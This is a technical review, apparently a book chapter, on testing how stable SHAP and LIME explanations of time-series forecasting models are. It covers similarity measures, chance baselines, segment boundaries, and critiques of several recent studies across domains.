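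The choice of units can also greatly change how much credit goes to two variables that carry the same information. Zhao and colleagues created two noisy copies of one signal, with a correlation of 0.98, and measured how much accuracy the forecaster lost when both were masked. Masking one value at a time credited the copies with only 50% of this loss, because the forecaster could still use the other copy. TempShap credited them with 104%. Exact Shapley values that treated each variable's whole history as one player credited them with 347%.

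TempShap's success in the deletion test when masked values are replaced with means comes largely from the signs of its attributions. The test first masks the values that reduce the error and leaves those that increase it until last. On the weather data with a linear forecaster, this order gave a score of 1.95, while ranking by absolute size gave 0.85. A score above 1 means that the model had a larger error with the values left in the window than with everything masked. With conditional replacements, ranking by absolute size had the highest median score of all the methods.

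The deletion test compared TempShap only with other methods that rank single values, so it does not show that single values describe the model more faithfully than segments do. The researchers also averaged each ranking over 24 windows and tested it on 24 others, so a ranking that did well in the test may still explain an individual forecast poorly.

On real data, the finer detail added little information about timing. Zhao and colleagues found that the importance of most variables was spread almost evenly over the input window. For the most important variable in each model, the average position was between 11.4 and 14.3 in a window whose midpoint is 11.5. A few equal segments would show much the same average pattern for these models, though an individual forecast may still depend on particular hours.

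## Measuring how stable an explanation is

Deletion tests and synthetic tests usually score an explanation computed only once. A planner who repeats the computation with another random seed, or starts each day-long segment at noon instead of midnight, may get a different explanation of the same model. A stability test measures that difference. The tester has to decide what to change between runs and how to compare the results.

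### What to vary

| What changes | Difference that signals a fault | Difference that may be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Any, because the model and the question are the same | None |
| Background | Two random samples of the same past windows give different explanations | A winter background replaces a summer one |
| Small noise in the input | The explanation jumps where the model responds smoothly | The noise moves an input across a threshold in the model |
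| Segment width or offset | The main effect changes sign or moves to a distant part of the window | Totals change because the segments cover different points |
| Retrained model | Both models give the same outputs on every masked window | The new model relies on different lags |
| Next input window | The attributions jump, but the data and the forecast barely change | New values arrive, and each older value moves to a higher lag |

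Only one row should change at a time. If a team retrains the model and also redraws the random samples, it cannot tell which change altered the attributions. The background row contains two separate tests, and *GroupSegment-SHAP* ran only the first.

A common measure of stability under input noise is the largest change in the explanation that noise up to a chosen size can cause. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that some sensitivity is natural because the model itself is sensitive. For example, the shop forecaster with the extra rule adds 6 units when the last two months are both above 105. If February's sales fall from 106 to 104, the forecast loses those 6 units and March's SHAP attribution drops from 15 to 12, although March's sales are the same. The explanation should change in this case because the forecast no longer includes the bonus.

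### Four measures and their blind spots

Suppose one run gives four segments attributions of 12, 10, 3 and 1. *Spearman correlation* compares the ranks in two runs:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of segment i and n is the number of segments. If a second run swaps the top two segments, two ranks differ by 1 and the sum is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

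*Jaccard overlap* compares the sets A and B of the k highest-ranked segments in the two runs, and *cosine similarity* compares the directions of the two lists of attributions, a and b:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²).

The *standard deviation* over R runs describes one segment at a time, in the units of the forecast:

s = √[ Σ (φᵣ − mean of φ)² / (R − 1) ].

The table compares the first run with four possible second runs. Spearman and Jaccard use absolute values here, as many studies do.

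| Second run | Spearman | Jaccard, top 1 | Cosine | Standard deviation, first segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 3, 1 (top two swapped) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 12, 10, 1, 3 (bottom two swapped) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 24, 20, 6, 2 (all doubled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| −12, 10, 3, 1 (first sign reversed) | 1 | 1 | −0.13 | 17.0 |

Spearman correlation gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so the values of 0.78 and 0.93 in the airline study do not show whether the most important lag changed. The correlation also depends on the number of units. With 24 units, swapping the top two gives 0.999. Jaccard overlap depends on k. In the first row, it is 0 for the top segment but 1 for the top two. Cosine similarity reflects the reversed sign but not the doubling, and one large attribution can hide changes in all the small ones. The standard deviation reflects both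 the reversed sign and the doubling, but it does not show whether the order changed.

The ranking of features in an explanation can stay stable even when the sizes of their attributions change. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to classify people's incomes and then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equal-width bins. The median Spearman correlation between the old and new SHAP rankings was 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Yet the attribution for age typically changed 59 times as much as it did when only the random seed changed. A planner who reads only the ranking would miss this change, which would mislead anyone comparing the sizes of two effects.

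Patel's comparison with the seed is worth copying because repeating an explanation with only the random seed changed gives a *noise floor* for judging other changes. For LIME, the new ages moved the raw attribution beyond this floor in only two of six binning schemes.

To decide how many ranks deserve trust, an analyst can compare the gap between two attributions with their spread over repeated runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how little the two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, their distance is

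d = [2Φ(z) − 1] / Φ(z), with z = Δ / (2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Attributions of 12 and 10 have a distance of 0.81 if σ is 1, but only 0.55 if σ is 2. A user sets a threshold and trusts the ranking down to the first pair that falls below it.

Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 rows from four tabular datasets. For random-forest classifiers, SHAP's trustworthy ranking was at least as long as LIME's on 74 to 100% of the rows, depending on the dataset. In a synthetic test, putting more features into the same range of importance left fewer top ranks distinguishable. Narrow segments can cause the same problem even with a good explainer, because dividing an effect among more segments leaves smaller gaps between their importance scores.

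### Comparing explanations with different segments

These measures compare two lists with the same entries, but an explanation with seven daily segments and one with 28 six-hour segments have no entries in common. Spreading each segment's attribution evenly over its hours, as described earlier, gives both explanations one value per hour.

Spreading each segment's value over its points can by itself produce a low similarity score after projection. In the earlier six-point example, segments of width 3 gave (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) and segments of width 2 gave (0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.41, although both sets of segment values are correct.

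When the narrow segments fit exactly inside the wide ones, adding attributions is better than spreading them. We can add the four six-hour attributions for each day and compare the total with the attribution of the whole day. With fixed replacement values and exact SHAP, any difference between the two comes from effects that involve three or more points.

Segments with shifted boundaries do not fit inside one another, so comparing explanations across offsets requires projection. A shift of half a segment is a much harder test of stability than a small shift. Moving daily boundaries by one hour, for example, leaves 23 of every 24 hours grouped together as before, which makes high agreement almost certain.

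Projection can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A week has 168 hours, but a projection of seven daily segments contains only seven separate values. A significance test that treats the hours as independent will greatly overstate the significance of any agreement. To estimate chance agreement, the analyst should shuffle whole segments rather than single hours.

### Aligning successive windows

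An analyst can line up the explanations of successive windows by lag or by date, and the choice can reverse the result.

Suppose a model forecasts each day's sales as the average of the previous four days, and the explanation uses a background of 100 sales per day. Sales were 140 on Tuesday and 100 on every other day. Tuesday's attribution is 10 in both the Friday and Saturday forecasts. The two explanations are identical if we match attributions by date, but completely different if we match them by lag, because the 10 units move from lag 3 to lag 4.

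Suppose sales are 120 every day and the forecaster repeats the latest value. The attribution is 20 at lag 1 for both forecasts, so the explanations match when compared by lag. They differ when compared by date, because Thursday's attribution falls from 20 to 0 and Friday gets the 20 instead.

For a linear forecaster with a fixed background, matching by lag compares the same weight applied to different deviations from the background, and matching by date does the reverse. Neither should therefore be expected to give perfect agreement. As with segment boundaries, lags suit questions about how the model uses the past, and dates suit questions about an event.

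*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for how much attributions drift between consecutive time steps. It treats abrupt changes as unreliable unless they coincide with an event in the data, such as a regime change. This is reasonable for slowly changing series. For hourly load, though, attributions matched by lag should change quickly during the morning rise, so it is fairer to compare them with those from the same hour on the previous day.

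*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) gives another score, for forecasters that weight time steps by attention. The score is the mean correlation between each window's attention profile and the average profile over all windows. A high score may mean that the profile hardly changes with where the peak falls in a window. Because the average profile includes the window being compared, the expected score for N unrelated profiles of equal variance is about 1/√N, or 0.71 for two windows and 0.1 for a hundred.

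Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed each series near the start, in the middle or near the end of a longer window and filled the rest with noise. They matched values by position in the original series and checked whether the values' order of importance stayed the same. They tested integrated gradients and two methods that replace inputs, so the results do not cover LIME or SHAP.

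The measure was Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Across five datasets, τ ranged from −0.11 to 0.32 for a Transformer classifier, from −0.03 to 0.48 for a convolutional network, and from 0.48 to 0.95 for an LSTM.

The LSTM's high scores are misleading. Balestra and colleagues found that its attributions were concentrated on the last time steps regardless of where the real series was. On power-demand data, one explainer reached a τ of 0.94, but its top-ranked inputs included only 4% of the real values when the series was near the start and none in the other two positions.

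### Chance agreement and constant explanations

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but often wrong. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) similarly notes that a meaningless constant explanation has zero sensitivity to input noise.

Using fewer segments also raises agreement. If two explanations rank their units at random, their top units match 1 time in 4 with four segments and 1 time in 24 with 24 points. The difference is larger when comparing their top three units.

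| Agreement expected by chance | 4 segments | 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same top unit | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average Jaccard overlap of the top 3 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Typical spread of Spearman correlation around 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

A single Spearman correlation of 0.8 between two rankings of four segments is weak evidence of stability, because a random ranking has a one in six chance of correlating at least that strongly with any given ranking.

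One simple correction is

(observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose the top unit matches in 60% of repeated runs. The score corrected for chance is 0.47 for four segments and 0.58 for 24 points, so 60% is better agreement for the points.

Random rankings are a lenient baseline for forecasting models, because recent values often dominate every explanation, so even explanations of unrelated forecasts agree more than random rankings do. A stricter baseline is the agreement between explanations of unrelated forecasts. If two runs for the same Monday agree no better than a run for that Monday and a run for a Thursday in another season, the agreement reflects a general tendency of the model or the explainer, and the explanation adds little about that Monday. Even a score well above this baseline doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct, so each stability score should be reported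 with a faithfulness score.

### Why LIME varies between runs

According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a cancer classifier, with 1,000 altered inputs per run and five features in each explanation. Only three features appeared consistently.

The variation comes from fitting a linear function to a random sample of outputs from a model that is not linear. With equal weights and units that are on half the time, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

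2σ / √N,

where N is the number of altered inputs and σ is the typical error of the linear fit. For the plain shop forecaster, σ is zero, so every sufficiently varied sample gives the same attributions. The extra rule leaves errors of 1.5 units, so 100 altered windows give a standard error of about 0.3 for February and March. Quadrupling the sample would halve it.

SHAP estimates from random orders follow the same square-root rule, which Zhao and colleagues prove for their paired orders. In their tests on real forecasting models, the average importance profiles varied little between random draws in eight of nine cases. The exception was a Transformer that forecast exchange rates. With few segments, SHAP can instead evaluate every coalition, which removes this variation.

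LIME's explanations also vary with the width of its closeness weights (the kernel width). A narrow kernel leaves only a few inputs with much weight, which has the same effect as a smaller sample. *OptiLIME* (2020) shows that widening the kernel makes the explanation more stable but makes the linear function fit the model less well. An analyst can therefore gain stability by describing a larger and less relevant neighbourhood. *BayLIME* (2020) reports no effective way to find the best width, and describes the usual practice as trying several settings and seeing which explanations make sense. This practice encourages the analyst to choose the explanation that confirms their expectations.

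*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices, one measuring whether repeated runs select the same variables and the other whether their coefficients agree. The quality of LIME's linear fit is not a measure of stability. In Patel's experiment, the median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including those where the attributions changed by much more than the noise floor.

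### SEGAL's remedy

In *SEGAL time series classification*, Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2024) trace much of LIME's instability on time series to unrealistic altered inputs. A classifier may respond erratically to series unlike its training data, so each random sample leads to a different linear fit. SEGAL changes three of LIME's steps.

1. A generator of the kind described earlier fills in the masked values.
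2. Each altered series keeps a random share of its values, between 50% and 100%, whereas standard LIME keeps about half. This produces more series close to the original.
3. The weights depend on the order of the distances. The series with rank k among N gets the weight exp(−αk/N), and the closest has rank 0.

With 10,000 altered series and α = 10, the closest series has a weight of 1, the 1,000th closest has 0.37, and the 5,000th closest has 0.007. Doubling all the distances doesn't change these weights, so one range of α can suit many datasets.

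Meng's thesis reports the tests in full. They covered two classifiers on 15 datasets, including one of handwritten digit images. Each value was a separate unit, and the score was the Jaccard overlap of the top 1% of values across 20 runs. The averages over the datasets are as follows.

| Method | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| OptiLIME (tuned kernel width) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
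| SEGAL | 0.76 | 0.81 |

OptiLIME, which only tunes the kernel width, achieves most of the same improvement over LIME. Both tuned methods have an advantage over standard LIME because their settings were chosen to maximise the stability score in the table. The thesis also includes a fairer comparison, in which the kernel width is tuned in both versions and only the way masked values are filled in differs. Using the generative model to fill them in raised the average from 0.69 to 0.76 for the Transformer and from 0.76 to 0.82 for the LSTM. The new weights did not significantly change stability, but they shortened the search for a good setting.

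The number of units seems to matter at least as much. PenDigits has 16 values per series, and even standard LIME scored 0.96 or more on it. ArticularyWordRecognition has 1,296 values per series, and SEGAL scored only 0.27 for the Transformer and 0.50 for the LSTM, where standard LIME scored 0.57. Grouping values into segments might therefore stabilise LIME with less computation than training a generator, although the thesis did not test this.

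Meng checked faithfulness visually. On the digit images, SEGAL highlighted the written strokes more consistently than other methods. Neither the article nor the thesis includes tests of SEGAL on forecasting models.

### The Bamberg study of numerical forecasts

In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) define stability measures for models that output numbers. In their example, a model predicts yearly electricity use per square metre for 1,262 Irish households from 14 characteristics, such as floor area and the number of adults. The inputs are not lags, so the study does not directly cover segments.

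The researchers applied SHAP and LIME to an XGBoost model and compared these with linear regression and an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). An EBM learns one curve for each input and adds the results, so it needs no separate explainer.

| Explanation | Model's R² | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on XGBoost | 0.670 | 100% | 0.697 |
| LIME on XGBoost | 0.670 | 85.7% | 0.634 |
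| EBM | 0.613 | 92.9% | 0.716 |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 14.3% | 0.660 |

To measure *consistency*, Haag and colleagues divided the households into five groups with similar electricity use and tested whether the spread of each input's attributions differed between the groups. The score is the share of the 14 inputs with no significant difference at the 10% level. A perfectly consistent method would fail about 1.4 of the 14 tests by chance. SHAP failed none, the EBM one and LIME two, so these results do not show that any of the three methods is more consistent than the others. The test compares only the spread, so it would miss a group in which all attributions were higher by the same amount.

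For *stability*, the researchers clustered the households by their characteristics and found the most influential input in each cluster. With k clusters and p inputs, where input j comes first in hⱼ clusters, the formula reduces to

stability = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] · Σ (hⱼ/k)(1 − hⱼ/k) / (1 − 1/p).

If floor area is the top input in eight of ten clusters and the number of adults is the top input in the other two, the score is 0.62. Usefully, random choices score zero on average, however many inputs there are. The stated aim was to check that similar households get similar explanations, but the clusters contain different kinds of household, so the score measures whether unlike households get the same top input. Naming floor area for every household would score 1, even though electricity use may really depend on different things in different clusters.

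*Faithfulness* is the average change in the forecast when the top-ranked input is set to its mean. Setting SHAP's top-ranked input to its mean changed the XGBoost forecast 6% more than doing the same with LIME's when the input had raised the forecast, and 15% more when it had lowered it. This comparison is fair because both methods explain the same model. The scores for the EBM and the regression also depend on how strongly those models respond to their inputs.

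The study combines model fit and the three other measures into overall scores of 0.930 for SHAP, 0.749 for the EBM and 0.418 for LIME. Before combining them, it rescales each measure so that the worst method gets the lowest possible value. As a result, LIME's stability adds almost nothing to its overall score, even though it was only 0.08 below the best. The separate measures are more informative and show a modest advantage for SHAP over LIME on this dataset.

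### A test protocol

The following procedure tests how much the segments matter for a forecaster that reads one week of hourly load.

1. Fix the trained model, the horizon and the background. Choose about 50 forecasts from different seasons and times of day.
2. Explain each forecast ten times with different seeds to measure the noise floor. Exact SHAP, which is practical with seven daily segments, needs no repeats.
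3. Repeat with segments of 6, 12 and 24 hours. Start each width in at least two places, half a segment apart.
4. Average the attributions over the seeds before comparing segmentations, so that sampling noise does not count as an effect of the boundaries. Add up narrow segments that fit inside wide ones, and project shifted segments onto hours.
5. Compute the same measures for shuffled segments and for pairs of unrelated forecasts.
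6. Run a deletion test on every segmentation. Mask the same number of hours each time, and use at least two kinds of replacement.
7. Return to one segmentation and vary the background and then the input noise. Report retrained models and successive windows separately, because the correct explanation may change with them.

The report should give the number of segments, the standard deviation in megawatts and the deletion scores. It should also give the rank correlation and the agreement on the top segment, each next to its chance level, and show how these measures vary between forecasts. Ten runs on each of 50 forecasts provide only 50 independent cases.

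If the explanations are similar across random seeds but differ across segment offsets, more sampling will not make them stable. The planner should then see the total attribution over a longer stretch, as long as that total stays about the same when the boundaries move.

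## Whether explanations hold across time periods, models and domains

Over the years, a planner's series changes, someone refits the model, and the explainer draws new random samples. Stability tests on one trained model leave out these changes. If a team refits its forecasting model every year and explains only the newest forecast, all three change at once, so the team cannot tell which one altered the explanation.

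### Separating the data, the model and the method

Suppose a shop sells 110 units every November and 150 every December, and a model forecasts December sales as

0.2 · lag 1 + 0.8 · lag 12.

One year the Christmas peak weakens, and December sales reach only 120. The shop then refits the model, which becomes

0.7 · lag 1 + 0.3 · lag 12.

With a background of 100 for both lags, the attributions of lag 1 and lag 12 are as follows.

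| | Old window (lag 12 is 150) | New window (lag 12 is 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 and 40 | 2 and 16 |
| Refitted model | 7 and 15 | 7 and 6 |

The model is fixed within each row and the window within each column, so comparing across a row shows the effect of new data and comparing down a column shows the effect of the refit. A planner who compares only the top left and bottom right cells sees lag 12 fall from 40 to 6 and lose first place, but misses that it stays first when only the data or only the model changes.

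The effects of new data and of refitting the model depend on which change is made first. New data lower the attribution of lag 12 by 24 under the old model but by 9 under the refitted one. Averaging over both orders, as SHAP does over the orders in which features are added, assigns 16.5 of the total fall of 34 to the data and 17.5 to the refit.

Repeating each cell with different random seeds measures the noise from the method. If sampled attributions have a standard deviation of 1, the fall from 40 to 6 is far larger than the noise, but the gap between 7 and 6 could be noise, and lag 12 would still rank first in about one run in four. The noise from refitting has to be measured separately, because retraining on the same data with another seed can reorder collinear lags. Only a change larger than that noise can be attributed to the new training data.

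The background must also stay fixed. If the team recomputes it from recent sales and it rises to 105, the values in the bottom right cell become 3.5 and 4.5, and lag 12 ranks first again.

The example also shows that SHAP values can stay the same while the relationship between past and future sales breaks down, because the SHAP values for a forecast don't use the actual outcome. When the peak first weakens, lag 12 is still the last strong December, so the old model forecasts 142 with attributions of 2 and 40, exactly as in the year before. The shop sells 120, and the forecast error shows the change immediately. The attribution of lag 12 falls only a year later, when the weak December enters the input window.

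### A price index and 190 refitted models

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Price Index Forecasting*, Ben Mrad and Alsowayyan (2026) used daily values of a Portuguese price index from 2002 to 2021 and seven economic variables. They trained XGBoost on about five years of data, tested it on the following days, then moved the window forward by 20 days and trained again. This produced about 190 models, each with its own SHAP values, which gave them nearly everything needed to measure how the explanations drift over time.

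They then averaged the absolute SHAP values over all the windows. Oil came first with about 230 index points, followed by unemployment (76), gold (46) and inflation (36). An average of 230 could mean that oil contributed 230 points throughout, or 460 in half the windows and nothing in the rest. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the explanations were stable over time, although comparing the rankings from successive windows would have required no further training. The abstract also names the exchange rate as a leading driver, but in the results its role is minor.

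Two problems with the data make even the average ranking hard to interpret. First, Ben Mrad and Alsowayyan gave every day in a month that month's unemployment figure, which nobody would have known until later. Second, they explain oil's positive attributions by the effect of energy costs on consumer prices, but the index looks like a stock-market index. It ranges from 3,596 to 13,702, peaks before the 2008 financial crisis and then falls sharply.

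The case for refitting is also weaker than it seems. R² was 0.94 with rolling windows and 0.04 with a single training period, but the root mean squared error was larger with rolling windows (521 compared with 434). The two sets of forecasts cover different periods, and the same error gives a higher R² when the index varies more.

### Two windows of the S&P 500

In its stock-market example, *GroupSegment-SHAP* applies the same model to two input windows. One precedes a 3.63% fall in the S&P 500 in April 2022, and the other precedes a day when the index moved by less than 0.2%.

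| Rank | Before the fall | Before the calm day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving averages, last 7 days: −0.009 | Moving averages, last 10 days: −0.008 |
| 2 | Dollar index and oil, last 5 days: −0.006 | Opening, low and closing prices, last 6 days: 0.006 |
| 3 | Gold, last 5 days: 0.005 | Gold, last 18 days: 0.004 |

Moving averages rank first and gold third in both windows, but the second-ranked group changes. The paper describes this change as a shift in the model's sources of information between market regimes. But the segments differ between the windows, so even the shared groups are hard to compare. The paper gives no similarity score for the two explanations.

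Two windows are too few to separate the effect of a regime from ordinary variation between days. With six groups of variables, two random rankings would have the same group on top one time in six. Even if the top group matched in only half of all pairs of calm and volatile windows, a single pair could easily match. The change in second place is also inconclusive, because two calm windows might differ just as much.

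A better test would use perhaps 50 windows from each regime, with the same segments throughout. If explanations were at least as similar across regimes as within them, the regime would account for little of the variation between explanations. The paper also defines its regimes by the next day's return, which is not among the model's inputs, so the window before a sharp fall may not be volatile itself. Sorting windows by the volatility within them would come closer to testing whether the model uses its inputs differently in turbulent markets.

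### Other comparisons between periods

*CredWise* (2026) measures how similar explanations are over time, but for a model that predicts borrowers' credit risk rather than forecasting a time series. The SHAP rankings of the model's input columns for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.9959. The top five columns were the same in both years, as were nine of the top ten.

The data changed too, as the study's population stability index shows. This index is

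Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e),

where e is the share of cases in a bin during training and a is the later share. The largest value was 0.33 in 2018, for the share of a borrower's credit line in use. Two equally full bins would produce the same value if their shares changed to 77% and 23%. But this index measures the change since training, while the correlation compares two later years with each other. The result therefore does not show that the ranking survived a shift of that size.

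High agreement is also unsurprising if the model stays fixed. In a linear model, a column's average absolute attribution is the size of its weight times its average distance from the background. These weights are fixed, so the ranking changes only if some inputs move much further from the background than before. Individual borrowers' explanations can still vary widely.

*Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) divides its test period into two halves and compares SHAP bar charts for a model that predicts low points in the stock market. The charts look alike, and the most important column has nearly the same average in both. The paper gives no correlation and calls the similarity strong evidence that the underlying economic relationships had held. That conclusion does not follow from similar charts, which show that the model treated similar inputs in a similar way. In the December example, the old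 model's explanation stayed the same in the year its forecast failed.

For supply-chain forecasts, *DriftGuard* (2026) subtracts each feature's average SHAP value in a baseline period from its average in a drift period. It treats features with a large positive difference as drivers of the increased error. But its SHAP formula explains the model's output, so a positive difference means the feature now raises the forecast more, which may make the error larger or smaller. In the first weak December, the difference would be zero for both lags. Finding the inputs behind an error requires attributing the error itself, as Zhao and colleagues do. Signed averages can also hide a change, since attributions of 20 and −20 average to zero.

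### Early comparisons of forecasting models

Researchers began comparing explanations across forecasting models only recently. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) noted in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* that most earlier work on explaining time-series models concerned classifiers. They explained forecasts of hourly household electricity use and daily drugstore sales made by two neural networks and a boosted-tree model. They treated each variable's value at each time step as a separate unit, giving 1,008 units for a week of electricity data and 300 for 30 days of sales.

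They proposed two measures of how well an explanation matches the model, but no measure of stability. Two features of their design still matter for comparisons between models. First, one of their methods replaces a value with the variable's average over the window. A household's identification number is constant throughout the window, so the replacement changes nothing and the number always gets zero credit, even if the model relies on it. Second, they trained a separate boosted-tree model for each step ahead, while each neural network forecast all steps at once. If the boosted-tree explanations differ between the first hour and the twelfth, the difference could come from the change in model or the change in horizon.

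### Four domains and several forecasters

Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) make the widest comparison in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*. They forecast six share prices, one building's power use by the minute, hourly pedestrian counts at 66 sensors, and monthly sales of 2,674 car parts. They applied TreeSHAP to a boosted-tree model. For Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, they trained a boosted-tree surrogate and explained the surrogate.

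| Series | Top inputs of the boosted-tree model | Top inputs of the Chronos surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Four lags and a five-day mean | Four lags and the expanding mean |
| Power use | Lag 30, then hourly averages | Rolling means |
| Pedestrians | Lags 168 and 24 | Expanding standard deviation |
| Car parts | Whether the previous month was zero | Expanding mean |

The middle column matches what we would expect for each series. Pedestrian counts repeat every day and every week, while 76% of the monthly car-part sales are zero. Widener and colleagues suggest that lag 30 reflects half-hourly meetings in the building, but they do not test this.

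The last column is much weaker evidence about Chronos. The surrogate had only general-purpose features with short lags, so it could not have ranked a weekly lag first even if Chronos depended on one. It also seems to have imitated Chronos poorly. A good imitation would make much the same errors as Chronos, but on pedestrian counts Chronos had an average scaled error of 1.47 and the surrogate 0.71, a result the paper presents as a strength. If both scores cover the same forecasts, the surrogate's forecasts must differ from those of Chronos by at least 0.76 on average, which is more than they differ from the actual counts. The two errors were close only for share prices (5.48 and 5.60).

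Widener and colleagues also used TS-MULE, the LIME method, with equal segments. For share prices, the classical ARIMA model depended mostly on the latest segment, and almost entirely on it for two of the six shares. Chronos's attributions were more even across segments. This difference may reflect the models themselves, but it may also arise because the researchers replaced segments with local means when explaining ARIMA and with zeros when explaining Chronos. A fair comparison would use the same replacement for both.

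Of these studies, only the one by Widener and colleagues varied the segments. They explained the Chronos forecasts of share prices with 20 segments and again with 10, and described the results as highly sensitive to segmentation. They judged this from plots and reported no similarity score. Each 20-segment explanation used only 200 altered inputs, and they did not report repeating it with another seed, so sampling noise may account for some of the difference. Each wide segment should contain two narrow ones, so adding the narrow attributions in pairs and comparing the sums with the wide attributions would have shown how much of the pattern remained.

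The domain also limits which replacements work. In most explanations of car-part sales, replacing values with zeros gave every segment zero importance, because most of the values were already zero. For pedestrian data, dividing 200 hours into 20 segments makes each segment ten hours long, so the segments cover different times of day from one day to the next. The same settings can therefore produce explanations that measure different things in different domains.

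### Twelve monitoring stations in Beijing

Using one kind of model at many sites avoids some of these problems. *The Quest for the Best Explanation* (2025) trains an XGBoost model for each of 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. The models estimate the concentration of PM2.5, the finest measured particles, from other pollutants and the weather in the same hour, so this is nowcasting rather than forecasting. Some versions add inputs from up to 48 hours earlier. The study treats each input column as a separate unit and uses no segments.

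Averaged over the stations, the SHAP values rank PM10 and carbon monoxide highest. PM10 by definition includes PM2.5 as well as coarser particles, so it should rank high almost anywhere, whatever the local pollution sources. The study does not report how similar the 12 rankings are. It also describes its SHAP values as static in time, so it does not show whether explanations differ between winter and summer.

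In both the LIME and SHAP results, low temperatures and high PM10 raise the estimate. But carbon monoxide between 600 and 1,200 has a strong positive LIME weight and an average SHAP value near zero. The paper attributes such differences to LIME's local view and SHAP's global one. However, SHAP also explains individual estimates, so the paper is partly comparing single cases with averages. Applying both methods to the same hours at the same station would isolate the effect of the explainer.

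The 12 models would also allow a larger version of the December table, with every station's model explained on every station's data, giving 144 combinations. If the rankings depended on the model rather than the data, the models would have learned different relationships, and if they depended on the data instead, the stations would differ mainly in their pollution and weather.

### A student comparison on energy load

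*A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Techniques for Short-Term Energy Forecasting* (Omura, 2025) compares the sliding version of WindowSHAP with TimeSHAP, which scores single time steps and prunes older ones that matter little. Both methods explain forecasts of a Dutch business park's energy load by three kinds of recurrent neural network, which predict the next value from 24 earlier ones. The study is a bachelor's project at the University of Twente, so its evidence is limited.

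Omura used human ratings to assess stability instead of computing it. Three people looked at 30 plots and rated each method from 1 to 5. One rated TimeSHAP slightly more stable, one rated the methods equally, and one gave both the lowest possible score. The plots showed forecasts at five different times, so explanations that looked unstable may have changed only because the inputs did.

The two explainers also ran in different software libraries, with separate versions of each network. Omura gave both versions the same structure, but separately trained networks can still learn different weights. The small preference for TimeSHAP could therefore come from the explainer, the model or the raters. The study did not vary the width of the sliding window.

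### What *NVExplain* measures

Li and colleagues keep the forecaster fixed and change the dataset. They explain the pretrained model MOMENT on data about electricity transformers (ETTh1), exchange rates, influenza-like illness and weather. Their method, semantic flow, measures how much the model's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward. They compare it with TimeSHAP and integrated gradients. All the methods score single lags rather than segments.

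For each step ahead, the test replaces the top-ranked lags with the dataset mean. The explanation passes if this changes the forecast by at least a set percentage, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags does. The table gives the percentage of steps whose explanations pass.

| Method | ETTh1 | Exchange rates | Illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
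| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

TimeSHAP beats integrated gradients on two datasets and does worse on the other two, so a ranking of explainers from one domain may not hold in another, even for the same forecaster. Comparing pass rates between datasets is less informative, because the minimum change needed to pass is a percentage of the forecast, and series with forecasts near zero therefore pass more easily.

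The paper's stability figures measure changes in the model's internal representation, not in the attributions. Small input changes moved the representation about 44 times as much on ETTh1 as on the weather dataset, yet semantic flow passed the faithfulness test most often on ETTh1. Measuring the representation's stability is therefore a poor substitute for testing the explanation directly.

Li and colleagues also report that semantic flow concentrates on recent lags in the weather data. The method gives recent changes more weight by design, so this is weak evidence that MOMENT relies on them. The published formula is also inconsistent with this result. It adds up changes from the newest lag back to the lag being scored, so an older lag can never score lower than a newer one. The lag numbering or the formula may contain an error. The differences between horizons come entirely from the chosen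 weights, because the measured changes in the representation are the same for every horizon.

### Findings that recur and findings that do not

The table lists what each study treated as a unit and how it assessed stability across periods, models or sites.

| Study | Units | Did the units vary? | Stability of the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Mrad and Alsowayyan | Columns | No | Not measured |
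| *GroupSegment-SHAP*, S&P 500 case | Variable groups over change-based segments | Recomputed for each window | Described for two windows |
| *CredWise* | Columns | No | Measured between two years |
| *Predicting Market Troughs* | Columns | No | Described from plots |
| *DriftGuard* | Features | No | Difference between period averages |
| Ozyegen and colleagues | Single values | No | Not measured |
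| Widener and colleagues | Columns; equal segments | 10 and 20 segments | Described from plots |
| *The Quest for the Best Explanation* | Columns | No | Not measured |
| Omura | Single steps; sliding windows | No | Rated by three people |
| Li and colleagues | Single lags | No | Measured only for internal representations |

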